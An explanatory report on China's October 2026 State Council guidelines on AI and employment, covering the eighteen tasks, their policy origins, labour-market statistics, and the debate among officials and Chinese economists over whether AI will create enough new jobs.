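# Job creation, new occupations and entrepreneurship in China's October 2026 AI employment guidelines

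## What the guidelines are and how they came about

China's AI employment guidelines are instructions from the General Office of the State Council, which handles the daily business of China's cabinet, to ministries and provincial governments on how to adapt employment policy to artificial intelligence. The document, no. 29 in the office's 2026 series, is dated 16 October, and the government published it on 23 October. Its title translates roughly as "Opinion on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly mode of development". The official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), translates *yijian* ("opinion") as "guidelines".

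The guidelines have two aims: to use AI to create more and better jobs, and to cushion the job losses it causes. This report covers the first aim. Officials believe government can steer AI towards creating jobs. Some Chinese economists doubt that there will be enough new jobs, or that they will suit the people who need them.

### An instruction to officials

An opinion of this kind is an order within the administration. *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), the full text as carried by the news site ifeng (凤凰网), is addressed to the governments of every province, autonomous region and centrally run municipality, and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council, but not to firms or workers. The General Office issued the text with the State Council's consent, so it carries the cabinet's authority over those bodies. It is not a law, which in China comes from the National People's Congress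 or its standing committee, or one of the formal regulations that the State Council itself enacts. A worker who loses a job to software therefore cannot sue under the guidelines, and a start-up cannot use them to claim a loan. Workers and start-ups benefit only once a ministry or local government has turned a task in the guidelines into a rule or scheme of its own.

The wording fits that status. Most measures use verbs such as "encourage", "guide", "support" and "explore", and several include the phrase "according to the rules", which means that existing eligibility conditions still apply. One task, for example, encourages but does not require firms to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large AI rollout and help them move to other work. By contrast, an employee whose role is replaced with AI has an argument based on statute that they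 can take to a tribunal. One of the grounds on which Chinese law lets an employer end a contract is a "material change in objective circumstances". According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Beijing's labour arbitration authorities published model cases in 2025 in which replacing a role with AI did not count as such a change.

### The eighteen tasks

The guidelines group 18 numbered tasks into six areas.

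| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Strengthening AI's job-creation effect | 1 emerging industries; 2 small firms; 3 start-ups; 4 new occupations |
| An employment-friendly path for AI upgrading | 5 traditional sectors; 6 slowing displacement; 7 assessing employment risk |
| Workers' digital literacy and employability | 8 education; 9 training |
| AI in employment policy and services | 10 delivering policy; 11 job services; 12 help with changing jobs |
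| Workers' rights and social security | 13 rights in human–machine work; 14 cover for flexible workers; 15 income distribution |
| Monitoring and risk response | 16 early warning; 17 research; 18 contingency plans |

Seven of these tasks are meant to produce work or prepare people for it. Under task 1, AI companies should cluster in the richer east, while inland provinces take on device manufacturing and data labelling, which means adding descriptions to text, images or recordings so that AI models can learn from them. Task 2 covers cheap AI tools for small firms, in the hope that those firms will grow stronger and hire. Task 3 is to support start-ups through government investment funds, open-source projects and incubators. Task 4 covers new occupations in the official classification, and task 5 covers the use of AI in factories, farming and services. Tasks 8 and 9 cover university and school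 courses and vocational training.

The other eleven tasks are mostly defensive. Officials should favour AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers and go slowly in labour-intensive industries. When they review certain AI projects that could eliminate many jobs, they should assess that risk at the same time. People who lose work to AI should get guidance, retraining and any unemployment benefit due to them. Further tasks cover algorithmic discrimination in hiring, pensions and injury insurance for people without a regular employer, pay systems, a special survey of AI's effects on employment, and plans for responding to large-scale unemployment.

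### Displacement and employment-friendly development

The General Office does not define displacement (*jiuye tidai*, literally "employment substitution"). In ordinary use, it means the loss of jobs or tasks because AI does work that people did. Lost tasks are harder to observe than lost jobs, since a firm whose clerks have less to do may stop recruiting rather than dismiss anyone.

Employment-friendly development is the official name for growth in which technical progress and industrial upgrading go together with more and better jobs. Li Zhong, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (the labour ministry), said on 10 October that fiscal, monetary and industrial policy should work in the same direction as employment policy, and that officials should assess how major policies, projects and industrial locations affect jobs (Beijing Daily, 北京日报, *人社部：实施适应人工智能发展促就业行动*,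 2026). The Shanghai news outlet The Paper interpreted this to mean that other policies need not give way to employment, because all of them can work together (澎湃新闻, *深观察｜促进高质量充分就业*, 2026).

Caixin Global reported that the economist Ouyang Jun welcomed employment assessments as a "very significant signal" but warned of tension with other policy goals. AI is a clear example of this tension. The State Council has set targets for the spread of AI devices and agents of above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, but the guidelines contain no figure for the jobs this spread should create.

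### From AI Plus to October

Those adoption targets come from the AI Plus initiative, launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public services. Its founding text, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is overwhelmingly about adoption, but one paragraph, on ways of working, contains much of the October guidelines in brief. Ministries were to use AI to create jobs and strengthen existing ones, promote its use where labour was short or conditions dangerous, support AI skills training, and direct innovation resources towards areas with high potential for job creation.

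At a press conference on 27 January 2026 about its work in 2025, the labour ministry said it was drafting a separate document on AI's impact on the job market, alongside a new five-year employment plan, as Li reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). Almost nine months passed, and several other policies came out first. On 30 April the State Council's leading group on employment approved an 18-point action plan to stabilise employment, which Li (2026), in *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment*, described as partly a shield against trade wars and geopolitical shocks.

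A cabinet meeting under Premier Li Qiang then approved the five-year employment plan on 5 June, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), and the government published it on 17 June. The plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), sets out the "employment-first strategy" for 2026 to 2030. One of its 32 items deals directly with AI and employment, tying the AI Plus initiative to start-ups built on new uses of AI and to new forms of human–machine work. *未来5年就业优先怎么干？* (张, 2026), a National Business Daily report, highlights other passages on AI jobs in emerging fields, new occupations, and cheap, lightweight upgrades for small firms.

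The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan* made the fair criticism that the June plan "explores" and "researches" much more than it builds. The June plan also drops the previous plan's target of over 55 million new urban jobs in five years, which China had met by August 2025, as Caixin Global noted. It keeps a ceiling of 5.5 per cent on average urban unemployment.

The labour ministry's plan for the same five years became public on 9 July. *实施人工智能就业创造计划 促进高质量充分就业* (吴, 2026), published in the Science and Technology Daily, lists three programmes in the plan: one for AI job creation in emerging fields, one for digital jobs in traditional sectors, and one to help workers change jobs. The job-creation programme was therefore named three months before the guidelines appeared. At the October press conference, Li Zhong promised an "action" on AI and employment. The General Office dated the guidelines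 six days later.

### What October added

The job-creation tasks resemble these earlier texts, and almost all of Task 5 comes from them. Its industrial and agricultural measures come from AI Plus, its phrase about moving business services up the value chain appears in the June plan, and the July plan had already set out a programme for traditional sectors. The service "scenarios" also come from AI Plus, which listed experiential, personalised, and "cognitive and emotional" consumption. The General Office kept the first two.

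For start-ups, Task 3 repeats word for word four pairings from the June plan, which link entrepreneurship with research results, industrial development, vocational skills and everyday needs. Support for open-source communities goes back to AI Plus. The guidelines add two named funds, one for venture capital and one for the AI industry, through which the state should back AI companies on commercial terms.

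Tasks 1 and 2 contain more new material, though their headline aims are not new. The June plan already encouraged inland regions to take over industries moving out of the east. The guidelines apply that idea to AI, naming data labelling and smart devices as the work to move. They also let eligible AI companies use an existing scheme of special employment loans for firms that keep or add staff. Low-cost upgrades for small firms come from the June plan. However, neither the AI Plus text nor the body of the June plan includes a dedicated programme to support AI start-ups among small and medium-sized firms, or a promise of equal lawful access to data and algorithms.

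The policy of recognising new occupations is even older. The labour ministry recognised AI trainer, a job that includes data labelling, as an occupation in 2020. Task 4 names that occupation and two others as sources of demand, and encourages local governments to add AI specialisms to the reviews that award professional titles. In education, the main addition is a push for "micro-majors", short groups of AI courses that students take alongside a degree. The training campaign in task 9, Skills Light Up the Future, was already in the July plan, with AI among the campaign's priorities.

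On job creation, the October guidelines mainly add detail by naming specific regions, funds, occupations and a loan scheme. This helps because a local official can act more readily on a named loan scheme than on a call to "tap potential". The buffer period and the employment-risk check in the review of AI projects, both defensive measures, are bigger departures from earlier policy.

### The labour market in 2026

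The headline unemployment rate does little to explain why so many documents on jobs appeared within a year. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 per cent in 2025, and the average was the same from January to August 2026, according to the state broadcaster's report (央视新闻, *我国将开展适应人工智能发展促就业行动*, 2026). The government's target for the year is around 5.5 per cent (Zou, *China to streamline its employment structure*, 2026).

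That rate comes from a household survey that counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the reference week. It is therefore a poor guide to the quality or security of work, and more than 200 million people in China are in flexible employment, by an official estimate that 张 cited. It also averages over age groups in very different positions. The National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 at 18.9 per cent in August 2025, a month when new graduates push the figure up. *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇*, a commentary on the news site Huanqiu (环球网), observed that the class of 2026 is the largest yet; the education ministry had forecast 12.7 million graduates. Many of the AI jobs and courses are meant for these young people.

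Officials also cite the number of new urban jobs, which reached 10.52 million in the first nine months of 2026, or 87.7 per cent of the annual target of 12 million. This is a gross count of people who take up work in towns and cities over the period, minus those who leave through retirement or death. It does not subtract people who lose their jobs, so it can be much higher than net growth in employment. In 2024 the count reached 12.56 million, while the statistics bureau's year-end totals for urban employment rose from 470.32 million to 473.45 million, a net gain of about 3.1 million.

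The gap matters for judging AI policy because displacement followed by rehiring can raise the count of new urban jobs without raising total employment. If a company replaces a customer-service worker with software and she finds work at a data-labelling centre a month later, she adds one to the count. China could therefore meet its target of 12 million in a given year whether AI created more jobs than it destroyed or fewer.

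## The government's case that AI can be steered to create jobs

The official count of new urban jobs cannot show whether AI creates more work than it removes. The case for expecting a net gain depends on how AI changes what firms charge, what customers buy and which tasks people do. Supporters make this case mostly in the state press, without equations, but simple arithmetic can test parts of it.

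### The official argument

Wang Yi (2026) set out the position in *强化人工智能的就业创造效应* ("Strengthening AI's job-creation effect"), published in the People's Daily on 20 July, three months before the guidelines. The title is a phrase from the national five-year plan, and the General Office later used it as the heading for tasks 1 to 4. Wang, a researcher at a Beijing centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought, argues that AI moves people out of repetitive, low-value work into more creative work and creates new occupations, such as AI trainer. Wang also lists benefits that a job count would not capture, such as factory robots taking over dangerous and exhausting stages of production and dispatch software sparing delivery riders wasted journeys.

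Wang concedes that AI will eliminate some routine jobs, and that it may lower pay and raise turnover, which makes it harder for workers to build up skills. Wang also says that older and less educated people will come under pressure. In response, Wang proposes steering AI by assessing the employment risk of AI projects, directing innovation resources towards areas that can create many jobs, and training people throughout their working lives.

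A more combative Economic Daily commentary of 29 November, *中国AI发展决不是“少数人的盛宴”* ("China's AI development is by no means a feast for the few") by 金 (2026), answers foreign media that doubt AI will raise employment or incomes in China. 金 describes the country's approach as balanced, systematic and gradual. 金 says China funds frontier research but also gives small firms cheap tools, and is building the whole supply chain, from chips to maintenance, which needs workers at many skill levels. It is also starting with uses of AI that assist workers, while training and social protection catch up. 金 cites as evidence a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,000 companies, but does not say how many people they employ.

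Supporters also point to history. Qiu Chaoyi (2026), in *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗*, wrote that steam engines, assembly lines and industrial robots all removed jobs and stirred fears of mass unemployment, then set off investment and spending that created many new ones. Qiu's evidence that China still has this momentum is weaker, because it relies on the same gross count of 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025.

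The People's Daily explainer *人工智能蓬勃发展，会提供哪些就业机会* (Li Junqiang, 2026) relies on a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs worldwide will disappear by 2030 and 170 million will appear, a net gain of 78 million. Li Junqiang attributes these changes to AI "and other factors", so the net gain is not an estimate of AI's effect alone, and it is not specific to China. The losses can't all be attributed to AI either, although *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (袁, 2026) blames it for all 92 million.

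These claims assume that AI can create jobs in three ways, by increasing output at lower prices, creating new tasks for people, and giving rise to new firms. As 郭 reported in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗* (2026), the scholars Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo group similar forces as a "restoration effect", which works against AI's "substitution effect". They found that most theoretical work is optimistic about the long run and pessimistic about the short run.

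### More output at lower prices

When AI lets each worker produce more, the cost of each unit falls. If prices also fall, customers buy more. 彭 (2026) adds in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* that lower costs also raise people's incomes and spending, so total employment can grow even though each unit takes less labour.

Whether it grows depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. The American economist James Bessen put this at the centre of his explanation of how technology affects jobs (Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*). In a very simple version, labour is the only cost, wages stay fixed, and A is output per worker relative to its level before AI.

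- Each unit now needs 1/A as much labour, so its cost falls to 1/A of the old level. The price falls in line.
- Sales rise to A^e times the old level, where e is demand elasticity.
- Employment is sales divided by output per worker, so it changes in proportion to A^e / A, or A^(e-1).

If a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units a week, and AI raises that to 125 units each (A = 1.25), the price falls by 20 per cent. Whether the firm then needs more or fewer workers depends on how customers respond to the lower price.

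| | Price (yuan) | Weekly sales (units) | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| After AI, e = 0.5 | 80 | 11,180 | 89 |
| After AI, e = 1 | 80 | 12,500 | 100 |
| After AI, e = 1.5 | 80 | 13,975 | 112 |

The same technology and the same 20 per cent price cut reduce employment by about 11 per cent when e is 0.5 and raise it by about 12 per cent when e is 1.5. Employment changes in proportion to customers' total spending because all of that spending goes on wages in this model. With e at 0.5, customers buy 12 per cent more units but pay 20 per cent less for each, so they spend about 11 per cent less in total. With e at 1.5, they spend 12 per cent more. If the elasticity is exactly 1, neither spending nor employment changes.

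A gain of 25 per cent is plausible for a single task, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most results from experiments in real workplaces at 15 to 30 per cent. But if AI speeds up half of someone's work by 25 per cent and does not change the rest, total output for the job rises by only about 11 per cent.

Bessen's history supports the official argument only in part. Manufacturing employment grew for more than a century, even in industries where technology was advancing quickly, because demand was highly elastic. Later, demand became inelastic, and further advances cut jobs. When shirts get cheaper, for example, people who own two will buy more, but people with full wardrobes mostly won't. Bessen's model reproduces this rise and fall in employment in textiles, steel and cars. Qiu's appeal to the industrial past therefore applies to AI only where customers still want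 much more of what AI makes cheaper.

The new demand can be for a different product, since households that save money on one thing can spend it on another. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, gives the standard example of richer families, who may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care. Productivity growth can therefore cut jobs in one sector or region, add them in another, and still raise employment overall.

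The simple formula also overstates the jobs created by this route because it assumes that firms pass on the whole saving through lower prices. If the firm in the example kept its price at 100 yuan and took the saving as profit, its sales would stay the same and it would need only 80 workers.

It also treats labour as the only cost. Suppose wages are 30 per cent of the firm's costs and bought-in materials and services the other 70 per cent. The same gain in output per worker then cuts the price by only 6 per cent. Even with e at 1.5, sales rise by about 10 per cent and the firm's own workforce shrinks by 12 per cent. Its suppliers, if AI has not changed how they work, need about 10 per cent more labour to meet the extra orders. If labour is the suppliers' only cost, employment along the whole chain rises by about 3 per cent. In this case the official argument holds for total employment, but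 not for the people who worked at the firm that adopted AI.

The French study described in Arab News' *Ignore the doomsayers* linked AI adoption to higher sales and employment within firms. Such studies alone cannot show whether AI adoption raises total employment, because a firm may grow by taking customers from its rivals.

Finally, the formula assumes that people do all the added work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) drops that assumption in a simulated market of 300 job seekers and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for positions alongside people. AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage. With a demand elasticity of 2, firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but 12 fewer people had work because AI filled about a third of the positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts a gain, 22 fewer people had work. The loss almost vanished at elasticities of 4 and above.

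Fofanah chose stylised parameters and fixed wages, so the simulation shows how firms can expand without employing more people, but not how often this will happen in China. It also lends some support to the official push for cheap AI, because firms expanded less and 28 fewer people had work when AI cost as much as a person.

### New tasks for people

Growth in output creates jobs only if some of the extra work still needs people, and supporters say it will. Shen Wei, who teaches at Central China Normal University's centre for research on language and language education, argued in 中国青年报's *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026) that workers can lose tasks to AI without losing their jobs. Once AI handles sorting information, first-pass analysis and routine steps, people can spend more time on quality control, difficult decisions and personal service. Li Junqiang gives the example of an online retailer that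 was hiring an "AI visual designer". Page designs that once took days now take hours, and the designer spends the saved time refining ideas and the brand's image.

Some tasks are entirely new. 彭 gives an example from older machinery, in which a factory that goes from two machines to four needs a second worker if each worker can look after two. AI systems likewise need people to train, test and maintain them. In the Yicai editorial *先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界*, Liu Xiaozhong (2026) expects much more of this work as AI moves from language into the physical world, because robots will need large numbers of small firms and workers to show them how things are done.

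The distinction between tasks and jobs is correct, but employers can still cut jobs when AI does only part of each one. If an AI system takes over a quarter of the work of each of four clerks with the same duties, three clerks can do everything that is left, and the employer can cut a post unless there is more work for the fourth. The same applies to the retailer's designer. If a design takes hours instead of days, the retailer will need as many designers as before only if it wants many more designs or much better ones.

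Job adverts give some evidence on both sides. *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”* (朱, 2026) reports a ShanghaiTech University study of hundreds of millions of recruitment records, which found that AI mostly reorganised tasks and seldom wiped out occupations. For Java engineers, for example, AI now writes the basic code, while system design and fixing failures have become more valuable. But the researchers also found that hiring fell in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because of the share of tasks AI could do alone. The pressure was greatest on entry-level posts paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month for document entry and standardised communication, the kind of jobs in which newcomers used to learn.

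That helps reconcile two claims supporters make about programmers. Liu says AI has not replaced programmers on a large scale. 袁 cites a Tsinghua University report that gives junior programmers an AI "replacement rate" of 87 per cent, but doesn't say how the university calculated it. Both could be roughly right if employers keep experienced engineers and stop hiring beginners. The new-tasks route would then work well for people who already have skills, but badly for the graduates whom much of the policy is meant to help.

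So this route works only if employers will pay for more of the work that remains, people can learn to do it, and AI does not soon take over the new tasks too.

### New firms

AI can also make starting a business cheaper. Li Junqiang writes that building a digital product once took a team and a lot of money, but one person can now use AI to write the code, produce the content and run operations. Cross-border online sellers use AI to write product descriptions in several languages and automate their shops. Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of labour quoted by Guo, sees such one-person companies as a new way to develop talent.

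These founders create jobs if they serve customers whom nobody served before, stay in business and eventually hire. If a new online shop only takes sales from an existing one, its founder's job may come at the expense of someone else's. The tools that let a founder start a one-person company also let the founder expand it without hiring. The route is most convincing where AI makes a new product possible and people are still needed to install, adapt or deliver it.

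Shen makes a related case for existing small firms, which employ many people but often lack the money, technology and skilled staff to use AI. He argues that public services and cheaper tools could help them turn efficiency gains into more business and then more jobs.

### What steering is supposed to add

None of these conditions is certain to hold, so the official argument depends on policy as well as technology. The measures for small firms, training and start-ups are each meant to support one of the three routes, and the call in task 5 for new kinds of service consumption is meant to raise demand. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi's (2026) Peking University review of research on AI and inequality, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等*, gives some support to the idea that governments can influence the outcome. Li and Wang conclude that AI's effects depend on which tasks it replaces or assists, and on workers' skills,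 how firms reorganise, and institutions.

The most distinctive part of the government's case is about pace. Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 jobs in one year and creates 100,000 new ones spread evenly over five years. At the end of the first year, there would be 80,000 fewer jobs than before, and the total would not recover until the end of the fifth. If the losses were also spread evenly over five years, the total would not fall, although just as many people would have to change jobs.

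However, slower adoption could also delay job creation if new jobs come from cheaper output. The guidelines address this by varying the speed of adoption by job and industry. The 21st Century Business Herald's *推动实现就业友好型人工智能发展路径* (2026) defends this as a better goal than a uniform rate. Varying the speed is a sensible way to limit displacement, provided that officials can tell where AI should spread quickly and where slowly, and that firms in labour-intensive industries can afford to wait while their competitors automate.

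Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, thinks the state can manage AI's effect on jobs. In a Beijing Daily interview published on 3 November, he said there was no need to exaggerate anxiety about AI replacing workers. He argued that China has the strategic resolve and economic control to set the pace of AI while protecting workers. He also said that China is reforming education to supply new skills, and that culture, tourism and modern services keep adding jobs that can offset losses elsewhere.

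But Zhang also warned that AI differs from the internet, whose core value was "connection". AI's outstanding ability is "substitution", he said, and the range of work it can replace keeps growing. He called the risk controllable if technology and industry change gradually enough for people to retrain or move to other industries. The State Council's own adoption targets make that condition hard to meet. His second reason also depends on households having money to spend on the growing services, and some Chinese economists doubt that they will.

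Shen supports the guidelines too, but he does not expect new jobs to offset job losses automatically. The new jobs may appear in other regions and industries, require different skills, and arrive later than the losses. Even if total employment holds steady, he warns, some workers may lose their jobs or part of their income.

Shen therefore recommends training that builds on what displaced workers already know and moves them into related occupations, because not everyone can switch to developing algorithms. He wants firms and officials to check what happens to staff before, during and after an AI rollout. He also wants the government to track the pay and stability of the new jobs, along with the effects on particular regions, industries and groups, instead of relying on total employment.

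## Why some Chinese economists doubt the new jobs will be enough

The government's case depends on households having money to spend on whatever AI makes cheaper or better. Many Chinese economists expect AI to weaken that spending before it creates many jobs. Farquharson (2026) surveyed their arguments in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, written for Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. The survey came out four days after the guidelines and previewed a paper with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

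Farquharson's survey covers the views of Chinese economists and other scholars, alongside state media reports and young people's social media posts. He found near unanimity that AI adoption will harm employment in the near term, lower incomes and weaken already weak demand, but no consensus on how many jobs AI will create in the long run. The survey draws on published arguments rather than a poll, so "near unanimity" describes the writers it covers, not the whole profession.

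The labour economist Cai Fang has set out these doubts at length. He is a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a post with the rank of vice-minister. In June 2026 the Communist Party's Study Times ran his article on AI and jobs on its front page. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* contains the article in English. Cai was already calling for an "employment-friendly model of development" four months before the guidelines.

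### How job losses could weaken demand

The worry about demand runs in a circle.

1. Weak sales and falling returns on new investment squeeze firms' profit margins.
2. To protect their margins, firms use AI to do the same work with fewer people.
3. People who lose their jobs or earn less cut their spending, and colleagues who fear the same save more.
4. Other firms then sell less, which squeezes their margins and gives them more reason to replace staff.

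There is some evidence for the early steps. Chatham House (2024), a British think tank, found that smaller and less competitive Chinese firms in sectors such as component manufacturing often use AI more aggressively to manage their workforce because their margins are narrower. That suggests thin margins push firms towards AI, though managing staff with software is different from replacing them. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) addresses job losses more directly, linking AI adoption in China to less recruitment for routine white-collar jobs and fewer mid-level positions. AP (2026) reports that a company laid off Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, and about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders.

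Cai argued in the Beijing Daily on 2 November that if AI destroys jobs, slows income growth and widens inequality, households' buying power will not keep up with productivity, and consumers will not be able to buy the extra output. He calls this outcome an "economic singularity", a term he takes from the American writer Steven Hill, and thinks good policy can prevent it.

This directly challenges the elasticity argument, which assumes that customers' incomes stay the same when prices fall. If prices and pay fall together, someone who has lost half her salary may buy less even at lower prices.

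How much damage the circle does depends on where the money goes. Suppose, using invented figures, that firms save 100 yuan in wages, of which workers would have spent 80 yuan. The owners spend or invest 30 yuan of the savings, so sales across the economy fall by 50 yuan. If firms cut wages by 50 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales they lose, they now cut another 25 yuan. Workers then spend 20 yuan less, and sales fall again by that amount. The next fall is 8 yuan, and the total fall in sales approaches 83 yuan. Changing the figures one at a time shows which links in the circle matter.

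| Case | First fall in sales (yuan) | Total fall in sales (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 83 |
| AI lets firms cut wages by 75 yuan for every 100 yuan of lost sales | 50 | 125 |
| Owners spend or invest 80 yuan of the saving | 0 | 0 |
| The state borrows to replace half of all lost wages | 10 | 12.5 |

The doubters fear the second case, because AI makes it easier for firms to cut staff when sales are poor. Even then, each round of cuts is smaller than the one before, so the slump eventually stops growing, though by then it is much deeper than the first cuts alone would have made it.

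The other two cases show how the circle could break. Firms' owners and AI companies could put their gains into new investment in China, but this is less likely when returns on investment are already falling. The state could replace lost income. Firms could pass their savings on as lower prices, which would leave people who still have jobs with more to spend. They could also sell more abroad, to customers whose incomes do not depend on Chinese wages.

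So far, national data do not show AI driving this circle. Cai told China Economic Net in June that AI was not the largest shock to employment. Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, blamed youth unemployment mostly on the economic slowdown, as Carol Yang reported in the South China Morning Post. Weak demand came before the current wave of AI, and the doubters forecast that AI will make it worse.

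### Losses first, new jobs later

Even economists who expect AI to create plenty of work eventually worry about how long that will take. Cai explained why the delay might be long at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, on 21 October. According to 新浪财经's *2026外滩年会｜当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026), he said that AI spreads unevenly across the steps of production. For example, a manufacturer can automate order entry and dismiss the clerks at once, but it will not ship more goods if its warehouse works no faster. Jobs start to disappear as soon as one step needs less labour, but productivity does not rise until the other steps catch up.

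Cai therefore expects productivity to follow a J-shaped curve, an idea he credits to researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. AI does not raise productivity at first, but later brings large gains. Workers can lose jobs before there are gains to pay for new ones. In a bad case, he warned, lower incomes and spending would then hold back productivity too.

He also thinks firms have too little incentive to create jobs. In the Study Times article he accepts that AI could in theory create at least as many jobs as it replaces, but argues that a company profits immediately from replacing workers, while the returns from creating jobs often come later and go to society as a whole. A firm that trains workers for a new kind of job may lose them to a rival, and other businesses benefit when those workers spend their wages. If Cai is right, the market will create too few jobs even when the technology would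 allow more. Gulf Today (2026) quotes him as writing in his recent book that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation."

Cai estimates job destruction in China by subtracting the net increase in urban employment from the official count of new urban jobs. This gives about 9.4 million jobs destroyed in 2024. He says job creation has been fairly stable for more than a decade while destruction has grown, so net gains have shrunk. The measure is a useful corrective to the headline count, but it is crude because someone who resigns and finds a better job can add to the new-jobs count without any job having disappeared. Cai attributes the trend to industrial change and automation in general, and much of it came before today's AI models.

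Evidence from abroad is less alarming. Mark Pearson of the OECD, speaking on the same panel, described a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries, including the United States, Japan and several in Europe. Among firms using AI, 11 per cent had reduced their workforce, and only 9 per cent of those said AI was the reason. That is about 1 per cent of AI-using firms, though Pearson put it at 1 to 2 per cent. More firms planned to use AI to expand their workforce.

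Those results are evidence against mass layoffs having already begun, but they are less informative about people looking for a first job. Cai believes some employers are neither dismissing staff nor hiring while they wait to see what AI can do. A firm that would have hired 20 graduates and hires none has not reduced its workforce, so it would not appear among the 11 per cent. Cai calls the present a short quiet period in which to prepare.

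Some of the new jobs may never be created, or may not last. Cai expects AI to move from tasks that need average skills to tasks that need the most expertise, and then, through robots, into manual work. In that case, AI could take over new tasks soon after people have trained for them. He sees great potential in jobs where people work alongside AI, but doubts there can be enough for everyone.

Work on AI-made microdramas, which are very short serials, is an early example of how fragile new jobs can be. According to Farquharson, the state supports AI content creation with grants and subsidies, and state media celebrate the jobs it brings. But the microdramas now face oversupply and an audience backlash, and young people are asking online whether further automation will take these jobs too. Official support has recently shifted partly towards human actors.

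History is also less reassuring than the government's supporters suggest. Several Chinese scholars have revived the term "Engels' pause" for the long period of Britain's Industrial Revolution when productivity rose sharply but wages stagnated. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, told a seminar on 22 October that workers in rich countries escaped the pause because they won collective wage bargaining, a wider division of labour created more jobs, and their countries extracted value from poorer ones through unequal exchange. The last is a Marxist claim that many economists would dispute. But if wages rose because of bargaining and new industries, AI could make a country richer for years without making its workers richer.

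### Employed, but in worse jobs

People may also find new work quickly and still be much worse off. Cai argued in Shanghai that AI differs from two earlier technological shocks because it starts by replacing relatively high-end jobs, so the people it displaces can only move down to lower-end ones. A programmer who becomes a courier still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not change, but her income and spending fall, which adds to weak demand. If enough people make the same move, average productivity could fall even while the firms using AI become more efficient.

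Cai also cites research on American workers by Louis Jacobson and colleagues, who found that experienced employees who lose a job usually suffer a large and lasting drop in income. The research supports his concern about individual workers, but it does not measure how many displaced Chinese programmers end up delivering food.

The sector that would absorb displaced office workers is already large. Guo reported that Yang Zhiming, the former vice-minister of labour, put employment in delivery, ride-hailing, household services and similar work at 85 million last year and expects it to reach 90 million during the current five-year plan. Yang treats this as a strength, but the increase is only about a million jobs a year, a small fraction of the number of students who graduate each year. Turnover will create further openings, but on these figures the sector is not growing fast enough to take in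 a large wave of office workers as well.

Farquharson found economists divided over such work. Some see it as a safety net until better jobs appear. Others fear that workers will end up in lower-paid, less productive jobs, and that employment will shrink when working hours could have fallen instead. If AI removes a fifth of the work in an office, for example, the employer could move everyone to a four-day week or dismiss one person in five. Dismissals are cheaper unless staff accept less pay for the shorter week.

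Flexible workers also have weaker protection because China built its labour and social security rules around the employer. Mário Centeno, a former governor of Portugal's central bank, said in Shanghai that AI is producing a labour market of isolated workers who struggle to bargain together. Ernst worries more about pay than mass unemployment. He warns of "algorithmic collusion", in which firms' software could hold down wages without any manager agreeing.

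### A national projection and the official reply

PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China* estimates how many jobs these technologies could displace and create nationally between 2017 and 2037. The accounting firm first estimated the jobs displaced in each sector, then added those that would follow as higher productivity raised real incomes and spending.

| Sector | Jobs displaced (millions) | Jobs created (millions) | Net change (millions) |
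|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 72 | 169 | +97 |
| Construction | 15 | 29 | +14 |
| Industry | 59 | 63 | +4 |
| Agriculture | 57 | 35 | −22 |
| Total (rounded) | 204 | 297 | +93 |

The central estimate is a rise of about 12 per cent on 2017 employment. It supports the government's view only if extra income and spending create jobs as projected, which the doubters question. If job creation fell short by a little under a third, the net gain would disappear. That gain depends on services, because the other three sectors together are projected to lose about 4 million jobs. The projection also starts from the economy of 2017, well before today's AI models, and its 20-year total does not show whether employment would dip along the way.

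Officials and their supporters accept that AI will displace workers, but dispute that it will reduce the total number of jobs. Geopolitechs reported that a researcher at a think tank under the planning agency called AI's effect on jobs "real and substantial". Supporters give historical examples of technology creating new demand, and Su Jian, an economist at Peking University, added sewing machines and computers to them.

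Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能时代，如何减缓岗位替代？* (2026) that the effect on total employment may be slow. Liang saw a lot of room for new jobs in developing models, running computing centres and maintaining smart factory equipment, but conceded that AI is replacing some work, such as coding, very quickly. According to some studies cited by the 21st Century Business Herald, the structure of China's economy may leave its workers less exposed than those in rich countries.

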